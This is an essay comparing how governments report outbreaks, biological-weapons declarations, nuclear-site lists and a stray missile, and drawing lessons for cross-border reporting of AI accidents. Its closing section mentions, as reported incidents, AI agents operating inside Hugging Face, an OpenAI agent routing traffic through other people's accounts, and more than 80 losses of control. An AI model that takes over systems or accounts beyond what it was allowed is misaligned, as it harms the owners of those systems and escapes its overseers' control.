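The first known patient with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, fell ill in southern China in November 2002. China first officially reported the outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003, when it had 305 cases and rumours had already spread abroad. The international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS. China later hid patients in Beijing's military hospitals from WHO inspectors. A military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed this in April. Within weeks the government had dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339.

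The International Health Regulations of 2005 closed the gap in the rules. Governments must report any event that meets the two-out-of-four test, whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries, and a government must give a first answer to the WHO's questions within 24 hours. This second power matters because the WHO long estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks came from unofficial sources.

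China used the new system well in 2013. Its laboratories confirmed on 29 March that a bird flu virus called H7N9 had infected people for the first time. China told the WHO two days later and published the virus's genetic sequence, which let foreign laboratories start work on tests and vaccines. The first patient had fallen ill in February, but there is no good evidence that officials had known the cause for weeks before reporting it.

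China did much worse at the end of 2019. On 31 December WHO staff found online reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, including a notice from the city's health commission. They asked Beijing for information on 1 January and got their first substantial answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow for an initial reply. Meanwhile, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

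An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reviewed these weeks for the WHO. It found that doctors in Wuhan had spotted the unusual cases quickly, but that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January. It also found that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January instead of the 30th, and that many governments then wasted February. In its main report of May 2021, the panel complained that health officials saw only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak. It wanted the WHO to be free to publish what it knew without a government's approval.

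South Africa's experience that November supports the complaint. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and its government reported it on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and dozens of countries followed. South African officials objected that other governments were punishing the country for having good laboratories.

Governments have since amended the International Health Regulations, but not to reward early reports or punish late ones. The WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) reports that the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and that the regulations bind 196 states. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm and set up a committee to help states comply, which has no power to penalise them.

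The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report. Italy and Israel also announced rejections. A state that rejects amendments stays under the older rules, so rejection did not end the 24-hour reporting duty for any of them. But the United States left the WHO in January 2026, and it is now less clear which reporting duties Washington considers binding. Chinese negotiators could reasonably raise this if an American official lectured them about COVID-19.

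### Biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other yearly reports to reduce suspicion. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), each report is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. Since 1991 a government with nothing to report has been expected to declare that on a form.

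The forms now cover high-security laboratories and defence research, unusual outbreaks, publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The support unit has figures up to 2021, and the last two totals below come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

| Year | 1987 | 1996 | 2003 | 2016 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 17 | 52 | 35 | 83 | 92 | 106 | 113 |

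It took 34 years for participation to reach half of the members. The number of reports fell by a third between 1996 and 2003, a period in which talks on a binding inspection system collapsed. The total for 2025 was on course for another record, with 108 reports by 12 September, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

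Help with paperwork seems to have contributed to the recent rise in reporting. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, said in a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) that the unit had run 55 training events since 2022. Between 2020 and August 2025, the number of members that had never filed a report fell from 62 to 35, and the number filing on time rose from 39 to 67. The rise cannot all be due to training, because a better online system arrived in the same period and the pandemic may have made governments more interested in biology. Still, some members evidently did not file because their officials did not know how to fill in the forms.

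The United States filed reports every year from 1987 to 2021, and China every year from 1989. Both governments can therefore keep up a routine reporting duty through decades of bad relations. Regular filing does not show that the reports were complete, and American officials have long complained that China's leave out an offensive programme they believe it once had.

The Soviet Union also filed reports every year while running the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted a Russian deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitting that the offensive work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992. Moscow therefore filed at least five reports while breaking the convention. The researcher Milton Leitenberg testified to Congress that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat (U.S. House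 of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

The people who prepared the yearly Soviet reports may not have known about the weapons programme the reports left out. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says that the programme had a higher secrecy level than nuclear weapons, and that probably only a few people even on the General Staff knew of it when Moscow decided to expand it around 1970. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first insider to reach the West, defected in October 1989 and told British and American intelligence officials things about the programme that the reports had never disclosed.

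The programme also produced the worst known accident of its kind. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and kept to this story after agreeing in 1986 to exchange information on unusual outbreaks. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

Few governments read the reports closely enough to find such an omission. Feakes's unit asked national contact officials about their reading habits at a workshop in late 2024. Of the about 60 who answered, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 29% said they never looked at them. Outside researchers can't check most of the reports either, because about 65% of those filed by August 2025 were closed to the public.

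Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and other experts for *BWC confidence-building measures*, and judge that the reports have not meaningfully increased confidence that members obey the Biological Weapons Convention. They point to low participation, doubts about accuracy and the fact that nobody has the job of analysing the contents. According to CBW Events, simpler forms would bring in more reports but less information, and longer ones might do the reverse.

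Members may soon agree on a review. On 21 August 2026 they provisionally accepted the section on yearly reports in a plan to strengthen the convention, after Iran and the United States both asked for more time, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreement holds only if they accept the whole plan. Their last negotiating session opens on 7 December.

### India's and Pakistan's lists

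India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have fought several times since. On 1 January every year, each must give the other a list of the sites the agreement covers, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Diplomats exchange the lists in both capitals at the same time, so neither government has to go first. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026). It came less than eight months after four days of missile and drone strikes in May 2025.

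The exchange of nuclear site lists has a more regular record than any other duty discussed here, but it requires very little of either government. Each already knows about most of the other's sites, and a government gains protection for a site by listing it. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are complete. In the first exchange, each country reportedly left out a uranium enrichment plant.

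On 9 March 2022, India launched a cruise missile by mistake during maintenance. It flew 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and nobody died. The two armies' operations chiefs had a telephone line, but India did not immediately use it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's military publicly described the flight the next evening. India admitted the launch on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction, and dismissed three air force officers that August.

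No existing agreement clearly required India to call Pakistan. A 2005 agreement on missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, and one from 2007 covers accidents with nuclear weapons. The negotiators had not anticipated this kind of accident. Yet India had good reason to call, since the missile had spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace and Pakistani officers could not know whether more were coming. Indian officers may have needed time to find out what had happened, or perhaps no one wanted to take the blame before an inquiry.

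### What went with honest reporting

| Accident | Could outsiders notice it? | What the government could gain by reporting | When it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Partly, from émigrés and intelligence | Almost nothing | After 13 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, in two days | Some foreign help | After 68 hours |
| Krško, 2008 | Probably not | Its neighbours' trust | The same day |
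| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes, at once | Expert help | Within hours |
| Bird flu, 2013 | Eventually | Help with tests and vaccines | Two days after confirmation |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | Yes, but not who was responsible | Almost nothing | Never |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Yes, within days | Help, at the risk of travel bans | After the WHO had asked |
| Stray missile, 2022 | Yes, in minutes | Less risk of retaliation | After two days |

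**Outside detection** seems to limit how long a government can stay silent, but it doesn't make the government speak first. With Chernobyl, COVID-19 and the missile, someone else had noticed before the official report. Detection had even less effect with the ruthenium cloud, where there was no proof of origin. These cases can't show how much detection matters overall, because the table would not include an accident that nobody noticed.

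Whether a state benefits from reporting explains some differences between cases that detection does not. China needed foreign laboratories in 2013, and India and Pakistan each protect their reactors by listing them. The Soviet Union would have gained nothing by admitting what happened at Sverdlovsk, and the admission would have proved that it had broken a treaty. But a benefit is not enough when officials are confused or afraid. India would have gained from an immediate call in 2022 but did not make one.

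**Protection from penalty** is the condition that governments have done least to provide. In the earlier example, where hiding an accident gains a government 10 units and exposure costs it 40, the government should report if the chance of exposure is above one in four. If other countries answer honest reports with travel bans, hiding might be worth 20 units, and the required chance of exposure rises to one in two. Each ban on a country like South Africa therefore raises the chance of exposure needed to make governments elsewhere report. Officials need protection too, because a doctor who expects a visit from the police will not start the chain of reports.

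A regular reporting schedule works well for facts that change slowly. States don't have to decide whether to make contact, and a missing report is obvious on the due date. But the Soviet Union met every deadline with false reports, so punctuality is poor evidence of honesty. A schedule also doesn't provide prompt notice of accidents, which can happen at any time.

It helps if reports go to a technical body that can ask questions. The IAEA and the WHO have staff on duty who can tell a serious event from a trivial one, and by asking a question on 1 January 2020, the WHO obtained information that Beijing had not volunteered. The biological reports, however, go to a support unit with four staff and no mandate to analyse them. In the unit's survey, 77% of the officials saw value in discussing the reports together, which suggests that many want their reports to be read.

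### Which findings carry over to AI

An AI accident that damages computers in the other country is likely to be detected too, so a government has good reason to admit to it. But the evidence here suggests that the admission might take days, and the agents inside Hugging Face needed only two and a half days. This is another reason to approve the first message in advance, since the Indian case suggests that officials hesitate even when a prompt call would make their own country safer.

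The origin of an AI accident will be harder to prove. Investigators traced the ruthenium with wind records and chemistry but still got no confession. An AI agent can route its traffic through other people's accounts, as OpenAI's did, and leave no physical trace that points to one country. A government whose company was responsible could deny it for longer.

Monthly statements, even when there is nothing to report, have a precedent in the biological forms. They would fit AI better than a yearly report, and both governments are used to the practice. The biological record also shows that each government should name the people who will read the other's statements, and that those readers should meet to go through them. Otherwise the statements could become as easy to falsify as the Soviet ones.

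The comparisons with disease and the India–Pakistan lists are weaker for AI because the state has most of the facts itself in those cases, while private companies hold many of the facts about AI. Fukushima is a better comparison. The nuclear convention makes governments responsible for reporting accidents at private plants, but the Japanese government could only describe the damage in the terms TEPCO was willing to use. Feakes told the biological working group that many national contact officials lack the legal authority to demand information from others in their country. An American contact office for AI would have the same problem until Congress or the companies gave it that authority.

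Nuclear regulators know where every reactor is and who runs it, but no government has a comparable list of the AI agents that companies are testing on a given day. An honest official reporting on AI could therefore sign an inaccurate statement more often than a nuclear regulator would. The other state should allow for this when it finds an omission.

Another difference, which is harder to overcome, is that reports of AI accidents can reveal a country's **capabilities**. A report of a disease outbreak reveals little about military strength, and an Indian list gives the location of a plant without describing what it can do. A report that an AI agent broke into a well-defended network shows a rival that the sender's country has a model able to do that. Governments have protected such information before. They made reports on nuclear weapons accidents voluntary in the 1986 convention, and most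 of them keep their biological reports from the public. A duty to report accidents with military AI would probably meet the same resistance, and a duty covering a company's most advanced unreleased models might too.

Minor AI incidents are common, which is an advantage over the nuclear and biological cases. Accidents that send radioactive material across borders are so rare that a government may have no practice reporting one when it happens, and no one can estimate how many it has hidden. OpenAI alone told state investigators of more than 80 losses of control, according to California's complaint. If even a few such incidents a year crossed a border, officials would get practice sending warnings about small failures, and each government could compare the other's reports with its own list of incidents.
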